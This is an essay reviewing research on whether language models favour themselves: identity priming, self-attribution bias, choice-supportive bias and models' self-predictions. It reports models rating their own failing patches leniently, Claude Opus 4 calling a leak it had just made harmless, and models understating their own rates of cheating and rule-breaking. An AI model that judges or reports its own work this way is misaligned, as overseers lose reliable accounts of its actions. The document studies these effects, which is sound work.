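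Lehr and colleagues call these results decisive, which seems too strong. Their account also suggests that telling GPT-4o it is *not* Gemini should favour GPT, or at least not harm it. Two wordings gave GPT 77% and 82%, but the third gave it only 38%. Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured Gemini under all the negative statements, including those telling it that it was not Gemini. The researchers allow that priming may play some part. The control does rule out the mere presence of a name as an explanation for the whole effect.

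Another possibility is role-play. A model told that it is ChatGPT may give the answers expected of a loyal ChatGPT. The researchers reasoned that a model playing a role should answer differently if the role included being fair, so they added that the model "should be neutral and unbiased". GPT-4o's score for GPT over Gemini fell only from 94% to 84%, and Gemini's score for itself stayed at 99%.

But the word task leaves little room for neutrality, because the model has to put one of two names after every word and is told not to answer randomly. The obvious neutral response is to decline, and GPT-4o declined much more often after the new instruction. The decision cases are a better test because a model can easily give two applicants the same rating. Here the researchers repeated the six versions with Claude as the rival, and the connected option's winning rate fell only from 66.1% to 64.9%.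 This is good evidence that the models couldn't switch the bias off on request. It is weaker evidence against role-play, since a model might play a character who tries to be fair but still favours its own side.

The last control removed the identity by replacing the models' names with "I", "me" and "myself" in one group and "they", "not me" and "other" in the second. With no system prompt, GPT-4o scored 99.9% for the "me" words and Gemini 78%. A version with "we" and "them" gave 98% and 81%. The researchers argue that the models could not have been playing an assigned role, since they had none, and that "me" must therefore already be linked with "good" before a model learns its name.

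That argument overlooks the effect of training. Developers train models to answer as a helpful assistant, and this training still affects their answers when the system prompt is empty. A model that matches "I" with "pleasant" and "they" with "war" may only be describing that assistant role.

### A self-image that one line can replace

Lehr and colleagues, who use the word "self-love", claim that models behave as though they had a favourable view of themselves, and that knowing their identity directs this view. They say that their results do not imply sentience, agency, free will or a human sense of self, and that models cannot feel a drive to protect their identity as people do. The experiments support the claim about identity well, since changing one line changed the preference in model after model. It is less clear whether "self" is the right word for what the line changes.

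People's views of themselves last. A man given a new name badge at work does not start to despise the person named on the old one. But GPT-4o did something close to this when the prompt called it Kingo, pairing GPT with "failure" and "agony" almost every time.

A defender of the self-image view can answer that people's loyalties also shift quickly. In the early 1970s Henri Tajfel divided schoolboys into groups on trivial grounds, such as which of two abstract painters they supposedly preferred, and the boys gave more money to members of their own group. They had no history with the group, much as GPT-4o had none with Kingo. Each boy kept the same memories and the same opinion of himself, though, and only his group was new. On Lehr and colleagues' account, the link between "me" and "good" stays the same in a model, and the name is more like the boy's group.

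This makes the view coherent, but it then depends heavily on the pronoun experiment, the only one to test the link without a name. The researchers chose GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the later experiments partly because these models did not reliably identify themselves. Four newer models that reason before answering gave the right family name in 314 of 320 replies without a system prompt. Giving such a model a false name would be a fairer test of whether it has a lasting self-image. If it still preferred its real name, that would look more like the human case. If a one-line false name still reversed the preference, the "self" would seem to be whichever name the model was given most recently. DeepSeek v3.2 kept a slight preference for its own name even when told that it was Mistral, so the answer may vary between models.

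### "Me" and "good" in human language

People write about themselves favourably, so a link between "me" and "good" could be a pattern in language that any program trained on enough text would learn. Lehr and colleagues accept that the link may come from "deep linguistic associations" learned early in training, and say this possibility needs more research.

Psychologists have long disagreed about what the Implicit Association Test measures, even in people. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one view, that implicit bias reflects patterns in a person's surroundings more than deep personal prejudice. In support, it cites simple programs that represent a word's meaning by the words that tend to occur near it. After training on ordinary text, these programs show many of the same associations as people who take the test,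 although nobody would say the programs have attitudes.

Text also reflects how its writers see themselves. *The Echoes of the 'I'* (2024) computed separate representations of the word "I" for writers of different ages and sexes. Women's "I" lay closer to the stereotypically female end of a gender scale and men's closer to the stereotypically male end, and the gap narrowed with age. This matched what psychologists had already found by studying people. The experiment shows that a program can recover something of people's self-image from their writing without having one of its own, though it concerned gender and did not measure whether "I" is associated with "good".

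Another weakness of the pronoun task is that "me" is ambiguous. A model that writes "me" after "love" may be describing itself, or it may be answering as a typical human writer would. "Not me" and "other" also sound slightly cold, which might lead a model to pair them with bad words. Replacing the pronouns with "the AI writing this reply" and "a different AI" would remove much of the ambiguity. Researchers could also run the original task on a model before its developers have trained it to be an assistant. If the link between "me" and good words were just as strong at that stage, it would probably come from human writing rather than from anything the model had learned about itself.

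A link in the language would still not explain how the preference gets from "me" to "Kingo". The model has to work out from the prompt that Kingo is "me", and treat Kingo accordingly. Defenders of the self-image view can reasonably say that this step is what they mean by self-identification. Sceptics can reply that any competent reader of fiction does the same. A model continuing a story narrated by someone called Kingo will also work out who "I" refers to, and will probably let the narrator speak well of himself. (The view that models imitate self-serving human writing develops this reply.) One test would be to leave the model's identity alone and say that the *user* works for Kingo. If the model then linked good words to Kingo just as readily, the effect would owe more to politeness or taking sides than to self-identification.

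Banaji is impatient with people who tell her that a bias is "in its training data", as if that excused it. She is surely right in practical terms, because an applicant who loses a job to a biased rating is no better off for knowing where the bias came from. But the source matters for the comparison with people. If models have only learned the way people talk about themselves, their resemblance to human self-regard is real but copied from people.

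### How deep the preference goes

Lehr and colleagues describe the bias as deep and foundational, mainly because instructing the models to be neutral had so little effect. Other work suggests that models can notice such biases when prompted to check their answers. *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, given the word-pairing task with social stereotypes and then asked the question in the title, immediately pointed out the bias in its own answers. Nobody seems to have asked this question after a version of the task that uses models' own names, though it would be easy to do.

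*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) tested self-preference more directly, using software that writes many different scenarios in which a model has to choose between options of similar quality, one of them tied to the model itself. For example, the model may have to choose between several abstracts for a research paper, one of which it supposedly wrote. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured its own option less often when it was allowed more reasoning before it answered. This was because it increasingly recognised its conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, rather than because it chose more evenly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model, favoured itself least of the four Claude models compared.

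Claude Sonnet 4 may still have the preference after declining to act on it, just as a judge who steps down from a case involving a relative may still care about the relative. But a bias that extra reasoning can keep out of the decision is easier to overcome than the neutrality experiments suggest. Those experiments used only models that did not reason first.

If a favourable self-image affected judgements generally, a model should also give higher scores to work labelled with its own name. The evidence is mixed. Chae and colleagues found that such labels change scores. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), models scored cybersecurity plans written by other models but labelled with the judge's own name, and on average the plans scored the same as when they were anonymous. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that revealing who had written medical answers slightly reduced self-preference.

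A strong association in a word-pairing task can have little effect on a model's judgement when the model has more information. Bai and colleagues found weaker bias in decisions than in word pairing, and Lehr and colleagues mention a similar difference for GPT-4o and gender. GPT-4o strongly linked men with male-dominated jobs in the word task, but it did not systematically favour men when choosing candidates for those jobs.

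## The view that models defend what they have just produced

On the commitment view, a model judges something more favourably because it has just produced or chosen it. The model needn't have a high opinion of itself, or even know its own name. If the view is right, a model will rate a text more favourably when the text is its own last turn in the conversation, and the effect should disappear when someone pastes the same text into a new conversation. People also come to think better of what they have just done, and psychologists have disagreed since the 1950s about why.

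### Why people come to agree with what they did

In 1957 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when their beliefs conflict with one another or with their actions. They can relieve it by changing a belief. In the best-known test, which Festinger published with James Carlsmith in 1959, students spent an hour on very dull tasks and then told the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Some received $1 for this and others $20. When an interviewer later asked their opinion, the students who got $1 rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those who got $20 did. On Festinger's account, $20 was enough to justify the lie but $1 wasn't, so the students who got $1 eased their discomfort by deciding that the tasks hadn't been so bad.

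In 1967 Daryl Bem explained the same result without appealing to discomfort. He argued that people often learn their own attitudes as an onlooker would, from their behavior and its circumstances. An onlooker would infer that someone who praises a task for almost no money probably likes it. When Bem described the experiment to other people, who had no dissonance to relieve, they also guessed that a student paid $1 had enjoyed the tasks more than one paid $20.

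Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper tested in 1974 whether discomfort plays a part. Their students swallowed an inactive pill and then wrote an essay in favour of banning inflammatory speakers from campus, a position they opposed. Some felt free to refuse and others did not. Among students who expected no side effects, those who felt free to refuse moved further towards the essay's position. Among students who expected the pill to make them tense, this difference disappeared, apparently because they blamed the pill for their discomfort. It grew among students who expected the pill to relax them. Bem's account doesn't predict these results, because a pill says nothing about a person's opinion of campus speakers. (Stephan and Gollwitzer later used the same trick to study self-serving attribution.)

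According to *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*, a paper on how people's avatars affect their behaviour, researchers came to accept that Bem's and Festinger's theories explain somewhat different cases. Bem's applies when people's attitudes are vague, and Festinger's when their beliefs clearly contradict their actions.

Another experiment, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, uses choices instead of essays. People rate several objects, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen object's rating usually rises and the rejected one's falls, and for half a century psychologists took this to mean that choosing changes preferences.

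In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that part of the change would appear even if preferences never moved. Ratings are imprecise, and the choice reveals which object the person liked better all along. Suppose a woman's real liking is 6 for one poster and 4 for another, but on the first day she happens to give both a 5. She chooses the one she likes better. The next time, she rates them 6 and 4. The usual measure is

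spread = (change for the chosen object) − (change for the rejected object) = (6 − 5) − (4 − 5) = 2,

although she hasn't changed her mind about anything. Chen and Risen had some people rate the objects twice before choosing. The ratings of the objects they went on to choose and reject still spread apart, and a choice that hadn't happened yet can't have caused that.

Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan replied in the same year with an experiment in which people's choices couldn't reveal any preference. They told people that the names of two holiday destinations would flash by too fast to read, and asked them to choose one. The screen actually showed meaningless symbols, and the experimenters then told people which destination they had "chosen". People rated that destination higher than before, but not when they believed that a computer had made the choice. So choosing does seem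 to change preferences, though by less than the older experiments suggested.

### Rating code in one's own turn

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, ran the closest equivalent test on models. They kept the work the same and changed only where it appeared in the conversation. In the baseline, a user presented the work as an unlabelled proposal in a new conversation. In the earlier-turn format, the work appeared as the model's own previous reply, and the user then asked the model to rate it. In the same-turn format, the model wrote the work and rated it in a single reply. The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on several kinds of work.

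In one of these experiments, models wrote patches for real faults in open-source software and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The software's own tests determined which patches worked. A model's score was the chance that a randomly chosen working patch got a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, so guessing would give 0.5. On its own patches, GPT-5 scored 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch appeared in its own earlier turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. It therefore ranked about 1 pair in 100 wrongly in a new conversation and 11 in 100 immediately after writing the code.

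Failing patches gained the most. Working patches had less room to rise because their ratings were already high, but that can't be the whole explanation. If GPT-5 had added a point to every rating, the order of the patches, and therefore the score, would have stayed the same.

In a simulation where a model handles a company's email, Claude Opus 4 also sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had just leaked the document itself. Ratings changed in the opposite direction five to ten times less often.

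The artifact view does not easily explain these results, because the same model judged the same code, with the same quality and wording. In a new conversation, GPT-5 could tell its failing patches from its working ones almost perfectly, so it had not simply misunderstood the problem and repeated the misunderstanding as a judge.

They are also awkward for the self-image view. When the patch stood in a user's message, saying that the judge had written it, or that another model had, typically moved the average rating by no more than half a point out of ten. The position of the code in the conversation mattered far more than a statement about its author. (Experiments that change only the label, which give mixed results, belong to the discussion of authorship.)

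However, the effect was much weaker, and often vanished, when the code in the judge's earlier turn came from another model, so position alone does not explain it. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, scored 0.99 on GPT-5's patches in both the earlier-turn and the same-turn format. This also answers the objection that the baseline prompt merely sounds like an invitation to be strict, because a stricter prompt would have lowered the ratings of all the code, whichever model wrote it.

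Ten models judged essays they had not written, about ethical dilemmas. Placing the essay in the judge's own turn made seven of them harsher on average. The shifts ranged from 0.74 points in the essay's favour for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points against it for Google's Gemma 3 27B. A general tendency to make themselves look good should have made the models lenient here too. The bias seems to require both that the model wrote the text and that the text appears where the model wrote it.

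Khullar and colleagues varied how many tokens Claude Sonnet 4 could use for hidden reasoning and found no consistent change in the bias.

They also ran a test much like Brehm's, in which a model rated each answer to a multiple-choice question, picked one, and rated them all again. Models tended to raise the rating of the answer they had picked, though less consistently than with code. Chen and Risen's artifact could produce some of that rise. But in the baseline, models also chose and rated again, and no option was presented as the model's own. The artifact should therefore affect both versions, so it can't easily explain the difference between them.

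### Hiding a model's first answer

Researchers can easily erase a model's earlier answer before asking it again, which they can't do with a person's memory. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to pick the right latitude for a city from two options. They then asked for a final answer, either leaving the first answer visible in the conversation or replacing it with "xx". This second request also included advice from a fictitious model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was neutral.

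Most of the results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. The table shows how often it changed its answer:

| Experiment | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| City latitudes, all advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| City latitudes, adviser disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Invented cities, with all the facts in the prompt | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| First answer attributed to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

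Gemma never changed its first answer when that answer was visible and the adviser gave no opinion. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points. All of this increase was overconfidence, because Gemma's confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy when the answer was hidden and it received no advice.

Part of this could be mechanical copying. To check, the researchers had Gemma decide which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and replaced its visible first answer with the wrong one. Gemma then abandoned the visible answer 74.5% of the time, against 8.8% when the visible answer was its own, so it evidently wasn't copying blindly. But the test is weak evidence for or against the commitment view, because a model that is highly confident of the right answer can reject a visible answer that would sway it on a question about latitude.

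When Gemma read that the first answer came from a different model of similar size, seeing that answer made no significant difference (last row of the table). Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the effect occurs only when the answer is the model's own, and they compare it with a human drive for self-consistency.

A model's answers are partly random, so some changes of answer have nothing to do with advice or commitment. If a model says "yes" to a moral question 80% of the time but happens to say "no", it has an 80% chance of switching when it answers afresh. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports this kind of return to the usual answer. When the experimenters put a model's less common answer in its earlier turn and the user then made a fairly confident remark, nine of ten models moved back towards their usual answer at rates 32.5 to 76.8 points higher, almost regardless of what the remark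 said. This closely resembles Chen and Risen's artifact, in which a second measurement drifts back to where the first would usually have been.

Randomness alone doesn't explain why the models stick to their answers, though. On moral questions, they kept their stated answers far more often than they would have by answering afresh. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, the hidden condition is the control, because the same randomness affects it.

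### GPT-4o's opinion of Vladimir Putin

In January 2025, Steven Lehr and Mahzarin Banaji, who also worked on the word-pairing experiments, extended Festinger's line of research to GPT-4o. In *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025), they had the model write a positive or negative essay about Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about a statistical curve. They then told it that the next task was unrelated and asked it to rate Putin on four scales, ignoring the essay and relying on its broad knowledge. Across 150 conversations, the model rated Putin more favorably after writing a positive essay than after writing a negative one.

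The researchers saw that this might be only a "context window effect". The context window is all the text a model takes into account when it predicts the next word, and praise in that text makes further praise more likely. So in a second study of 900 conversations, they varied whether GPT-4o was offered a choice about which essay to write. Half the prompts ordered it to write a particular essay. The other half said that it could choose freely, but that one kind would be more useful because the researchers already had plenty of the other. Experimenters use much the same wording with people, whose attitudes usually shift little or not at all when they have no choice.

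Subtracting the control group's rating gives these shifts, in standard deviations of the ratings:

| Essay | No choice | Apparent choice |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +0.95 | +1.24 |
| Negative | −0.81 | −1.09 |

Choice increased the shift by about a third in both directions. Better essays don't seem to be responsible. Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate the essays' quality and positivity, and adjusting for these ratings barely changed the result. They infer that GPT-4o has "some functional analog" of a human sense of self, but deny that this implies consciousness or free will.

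The table also shows how much GPT-4o differed from people. About three-quarters of the gap between the positive and negative essays appeared even when the model had no choice. Only the remaining quarter needs an explanation beyond context, and the two prompts differed in more than choice. The no-choice prompt gave a bare order, while the other explained what the researchers needed and why. Models often respond to small changes in wording, so a fair test would use many versions of each prompt, including some that explain the researchers' needs but offer no choice.

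Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study three times with one change. GPT-4o wrote the essay in half the conversations, and the user supplied it in the other half. GPT-4o's ratings moved toward the essay's position in both cases. If its ratings shift even when it has only read an essay, the shift alone is not evidence that it is reconciling its opinion with its own behaviour.

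But Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the study that varied choice, on which the argument for a self depends. Their claim that a model does not meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's also goes beyond their results. A chat model receives markers showing whose turn each passage belongs to, and the judges in Khullar and colleagues' study clearly responded to them. Lehr and colleagues answered in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, and that new data invalidated the criticism.

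Models don't shift their attitudes in every set-up. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) used language models to simulate the participants in classic attitude experiments. Some simulated participants followed written rules based on Festinger's theory, some on Bem's, and some on Elliot Aronson's, which holds that people change their attitudes to stay consistent with their view of themselves. A minimal version without such rules showed no attitude change in any condition. Playing a participant is different from answering as oneself, but the result suggests that a model's general knowledge of how people behave is not always enough to produce attitude change.

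### Explaining a choice after making it

Choice-supportive bias is the human tendency to remember or describe a chosen option as better than it was. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues tested 19 models for this bias using two kinds of experiment.

In the memory version, a model chose between pairs of options, such as two cars, each with ten good and bad features, and then had to match each feature to its option. Most models matched good features more accurately for the options they had chosen than for those they had rejected. The description was still in the conversation, so these errors were misreadings, not failures of memory. GPT models also tended to attribute bad features to their chosen options, which looks more like a tendency to attribute any feature to the chosen option than a bias in its favor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant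 bias.

The other version required no recall. Each of two job candidates had three good, three bad and three neutral traits, and after one had been chosen, a model explained what the neutral traits meant. Another model scored the explanations from −5 to 5. Most models described the chosen candidate's neutral traits neutrally or favourably, and all models described the rejected candidate's unfavourably. Zhuang and colleagues report that the bias grew when the prompt suggested that the model was in control of the decision, as dissonance theory predicts. They gave the same task to 284 university-educated people, who were more biased than some of the models.

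Chen and Risen's objection is fairly strong in the case of the job candidates. If a model takes "prefers to work alone" as a sign of focus, it may choose that candidate partly for that reason and explain the trait favourably afterwards. Its opinion of the trait would then have caused the choice. Shuffling the traits between candidates doesn't prevent this. Researchers could instead assign the choice at random, as Sharot and colleagues did with holidays, and tell the model that the choice was its own.

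The same group later found that training could remove most of the bias. In *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), they trained models on 2,500 examples, many of which evaluated the same feature once as part of a chosen option and once as part of a rejected one. In the memory task, GPT-4o's accuracy gap on good features fell from 12 percentage points to 1.

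### Mistakes that models correct only for other people

Another form of commitment appears when a model fails to correct its own mistakes. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same error either in a user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. When a user wrote that 1 + 1 was 3, a model pointed out the mistake. When the words "The answer is 3" stood in its own reply, it simply stopped there. Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

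blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own turn) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's turn).

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 20% of the time after the same error in its own turn, its blind spot is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason before answering. The models had the knowledge to fix these errors, because they fixed them when they appeared in a user's turn.

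Tsui traces the failure to training data. The example answers that developers use to train assistants are usually polished, and the typical one contains no "wait" or "hold on" followed by a correction. Training one model on 5,306 examples that did include such corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, without extra training, reduced it by 89% on average. Models trained to reason at length, on data full of corrections, had little or no blind spot. If models had a real need to defend their answers, adding one word would probably not have such a large effect.

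Despite the similar name, this blind spot has little to do with the human bias blind spot, which concerns how biased people think they are. It also doesn't show that authorship matters. Tsui inserted the errors into the models' replies, and notes that the design can't separate the effect of whose turn contained the error from the effect of its position. A model has to interrupt itself to correct an error in its own reply, whereas it corrects a user in a new reply, where corrections are ordinary. When mistakes that models had made themselves appeared in a user's turn instead, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They probably couldn't have caught many of the rest anyway.

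Tsui's results partly conflict with those of Khullar and colleagues. Tsui found a large effect with errors that the model had not made, while Khullar and colleagues found an effect mostly when the model was judging its own code. Reasoning models largely avoided the problem in Tsui's tests, but extra reasoning didn't reduce the bias in ratings that Khullar and colleagues measured. The most likely explanation is that Tsui tested whether a model would correct itself without being asked, whereas Khullar and colleagues explicitly asked for a verdict.

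If models missed errors mainly because they were committed to their own work, reviewing it in a new conversation should help a good deal. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, then had the same model look for them. Song scored each review by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were real. Reviews in new conversations scored 28.6%, against 27.1% for a review in the original conversation, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in the original conversation scored lower, at 21.7%. These results give the commitment view little support, but the test was small, and the model had not committed itself to the planted errors by making them.

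### Explanations without a motive

A language model's next word depends on all the text before it, so earlier answers should have some influence on later ones. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) finds that once a behaviour has appeared in a conversation, it tends to persist in later turns. The paper treats each conversation as a chain of two states, with the behaviour present or absent, and adds the probabilities of staying in each state. The sum would be 1 if the previous turn made no difference, and a higher sum means that behaviour carries over from one turn to the next.

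*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) measures how far a "yes" or "no" placed in a model's earlier turn shifts the odds of a "yes" to a different question. The effect appears even in base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants. In these and the smallest assistants, ten attention heads (components that bring information from earlier text to the current word) accounted for all of the effect. In models with 70 billion parameters or more, ten heads accounted for only 28% to 40%, so the effect seems to depend on more of the network in larger models. Base models have no reputation as assistants to defend, so the part of the effect that appears in them can arise without one.

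But a general pull from context can't explain why Gemma stuck to its own answer but not to the same kind of answer from another model. It also can't easily explain why judges were lenient towards their own code but not towards other code in the same position. Ownership has to be part of the explanation for both results.

One possible explanation, which involves no wish to be right, is that having given an answer is evidence for it. A doctor who finds "not appendicitis" in her own notes has good reason to trust it even if she has forgotten the examination, because she presumably had grounds at the time. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a model's visible answer may likewise stand in for the evidence that produced it.

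Treating its own earlier answer as evidence would be sensible if the model had lost information between the two questions. But in the latitude experiment, Gemma had the same question and the same knowledge both times, so counting its first answer as further support meant counting the same evidence twice. Another model's answer would have been more informative, since it might have reflected knowledge that Gemma lacked, but Gemma disregarded it. Models could still have learned to treat their own answers as evidence because doing so usually works. If so, Gemma was applying a useful rule in a case where it fails, which doesn't require a motive either.

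Gemma's response to criticism also counts against a need to defend itself. Kumaran and colleagues compared its confidence with that of an ideal reasoner using Bayes' rule. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Its confidence should fall to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63,

so it should keep its answer. With the first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have, which in this example would take it to about 37% and make it switch. Even when the answer was visible, it gave opposing advice about twice the proper weight. It gave supporting advice roughly the right weight. Someone protecting his opinion of himself would be expected to do the reverse, welcoming agreement and explaining criticism away.

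Longer conversations show a similar pattern. In the first experiments in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), models initially defended basic claims against sceptical arguments and social pressure, but gave way once the conversation had led them into contradictions, even though nobody had offered evidence against the claims. Across these studies, models stick to their answers when nobody objects but give them up too easily when somebody does. The influence of a model's own earlier text, combined with training to be agreeable, would explain both behaviours.

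### How close this comes to the IKEA effect

One common explanation of the IKEA effect, drawn from dissonance theory, is that people value a box they assembled highly to justify the effort of assembling it. A model has no comparable effort to justify. It produces a long program by the same process as a short one, one token at a time, and nothing in that process makes later lines more of a sacrifice than earlier ones.

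The evidence suggests that the bias doesn't require effort. Gemma became overconfident after merely choosing between "a" and "b", which takes a model almost no work. In Khullar and colleagues' tests, longer hidden reasoning sometimes weakened the bias, though the tests weren't designed to measure effort. The closer human parallel is therefore the blind choice of a holiday, where people had built nothing but still came to prefer the one they thought they had picked.

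Information about authorship also affects people and models differently. People who built a box would presumably still value it the next morning, but telling a model in a new conversation that it wrote a patch hardly affects its rating of the patch. However, both effects depend on the finished product still being there. The IKEA effect weakened when people took their Lego sets apart, and Gemma's tendency to stick with its answer disappeared when the experimenters replaced the answer with "xx".

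Researchers could test whether effort affects a model's ratings by having it reach the same patch once quickly and once after many failed attempts, then rate the patch each time in the same conversation. If the model rated a patch that failed its tests higher after the longer route, the comparison with the IKEA effect would be much stronger.

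## The view that models reproduce self-serving habits from human writing

The inheritance view holds that language models learned to favour themselves from human writing. People often explain their own conduct in job applications, match reports, letters to shareholders and posts about their divorces, and they tend to present themselves favourably. To predict such text, a model has to learn that "I failed the exam because" often continues with the unfair questions or the noise next door, while "he failed the exam because" is more likely to continue with something about him. Developers then train the model to write as "I", and its answers about itself follow the patterns it learned from people writing about themselves. On this view, a model can favour itself without having a favourable self-image or any commitment to its earlier answers.

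On this view, models should show the whole set of human biases, because people's writing contains all of them. A model that has learned to make excuses should also rate itself above average, overlook its own biases and overvalue what it owns. The biases should also depend on the role the prompt gives the model, so that the same model excuses a failure when cast as the one who failed and finds fault when cast as an onlooker.

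Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, started from the same idea. Models learn from text that people wrote and from people's ratings of their answers, so human biases are likely to get in. The researchers tested 20 models for 30 biases, using pairs of management decisions that differed in one crucial detail. In its usual form, the score for a pair was

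score = (answer to one version − answer to the other) / (larger of the two answers),

so 0 means that the detail made no difference. Most of the 30 biases appeared in most models. GPT-4o averaged 0.59 for self-serving bias, which is what a model would score by answering 7 to one version and about 3 to the other. But it averaged only 0.06 for the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more because one owns it.

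The later training that turns a model into a helpful assistant complicates this view. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), which covers how models rate feelings about winning and losing money, gives two possible origins for a positive slant in their answers. Later training may favour agreeable language because people prefer it, or the slant may already be in human language, which is not a neutral record of experience. Every effect below has the same two possible origins.

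### Excuses and blame

In psychology, actor-observer asymmetry is the tendency to explain one's own behaviour by the situation and other people's by their character. For example, a man who arrives late blames the traffic, while the colleague who waited for him thinks he is disorganised. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, tested models for this tendency with 200 records of AI agents failing at work such as coding, translation and customer service. GPT-5.1 wrote the records so that each failure could plausibly be the agent's fault or the result of something outside it, such as vague instructions or poor data.

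Each model read every record twice and had to choose between the two explanations. The system prompt cast it as the agent that had failed (the "actor") on one reading and as an outside auditor (the "observer") on the other, and nothing else changed. In half the records the agent was working for a person, and in the other half it was carrying out another AI agent's plan. The table shows the results per 100 records:

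| Model | Agent worked with | Actor blames circumstances, observer blames agent | Reverse | Both blame agent | Both blame circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | A person | 5 | 1 | 94 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | A person | 13 | 2 | 83 | 2 |
| GPT-5.1 | Another agent | 23 | 3 | 42 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Another agent | 31 | 8 | 31 | 30 |

A model that switched answers at random would do so about equally often in both directions, so the reverse cases give a rough measure of noise. Subtracting them leaves a net shift of 20 records in 100 for GPT-5.1 and 23 for DeepSeek-V3.2 when both parties were AI agents. When the other party was a person, the net shifts were 4 and 11. GPT-5.1's shift of 4 came from five cases in one direction and one in the other, which could easily be chance.

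Li and colleagues say that models inherit such biases from human text. Their test fits that view, because changing the role was enough to shift the models' answers, even though the models had done none of the failed work and so had no record of their own to protect. But an auditor's job is to look for faults, so the auditor role could have produced much of the shift without any tendency to make excuses. A third version of the test with no role would show which of the two roles moved the answers.

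The records also described only failures. Bertram Malle's 2006 meta-analysis found that people show the actor-observer asymmetry for bad events but reverse it for good ones, as self-serving attribution would produce. Records of ambiguous successes would show whether models reverse it too.

GPT-5.1's treatment of people runs against the inheritance view. When an agent had failed a person, GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in both roles in 94 records out of 100. When an agent had failed another agent, it did so in only 42. Human writing is not full of employees who insist that the customer's instructions were perfectly clear. Li and colleagues leave the pattern for later research, but training models to be polite to their users would explain it. (The two sets contain different stories, so the agents may also have looked more at fault in one of them.)

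In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave agents successes and failures of their own in a game that 764 people had already played. Two players each choose how far to advance towards a larger reward, knowing that a predator is more likely to catch them the further they go. The midpoint of their choices determines where the pair ends up, and they share the gain or loss equally. Each player then divides the credit for a reward, or the blame for a capture, between the two of them.

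On a scale from 0 to 1, people claimed 0.081 more of the credit than of the blame. The agents claimed 0.031 more, so their self-serving gap was a little over a third the size of the human one.

Agents and people both took more responsibility when they had advanced further than their partner, but the effect was larger for failures in people and for successes in agents. Going two steps further than a partner added about 0.08 to the credit people claimed for a success and 0.13 to the blame they accepted for a failure. For agents, the figures were about 0.10 and 0.07. If the agents had simply learned a weaker version of the human habit, both of their figures should have been smaller than people's, with the figure for failures still the larger of the two.

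All 800 agents were copies of one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and each agent's prompt gave it a cautious, neutral or bold attitude to risk. Okada and colleagues point out that these personas may have made the agents more predictable than people. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can take more credit than blame for its own results, but weak evidence of how common this is.

### Rating oneself against others

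In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) came close to testing for the better-than-average effect. They measured how often models did things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objected, cheat on a graded task or break a company's rules. They then asked each model to predict those rates, either for "you" or for "capable AI agents in general". The models included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

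When asked about harmful behaviour, models predicted rates for "you" that averaged 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. For example, a model that predicted AI agents would give in to users 40% of the time would typically predict 25% for itself. Models also predicted that "you" would get more test questions right. On a measure that was neither good nor bad, the wording made no difference. People show much the same pattern, seeing themselves as having fewer faults and more merits than their peers.

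The models were not simply right to think well of themselves. Their direct predictions of their own harmful behaviour were on average 19 points below the measured rates, and asking about AI agents in general removed most of this error. (Blandfort and Pawar added the comparison between the two wordings after seeing their results, so it would benefit from a fresh test.)

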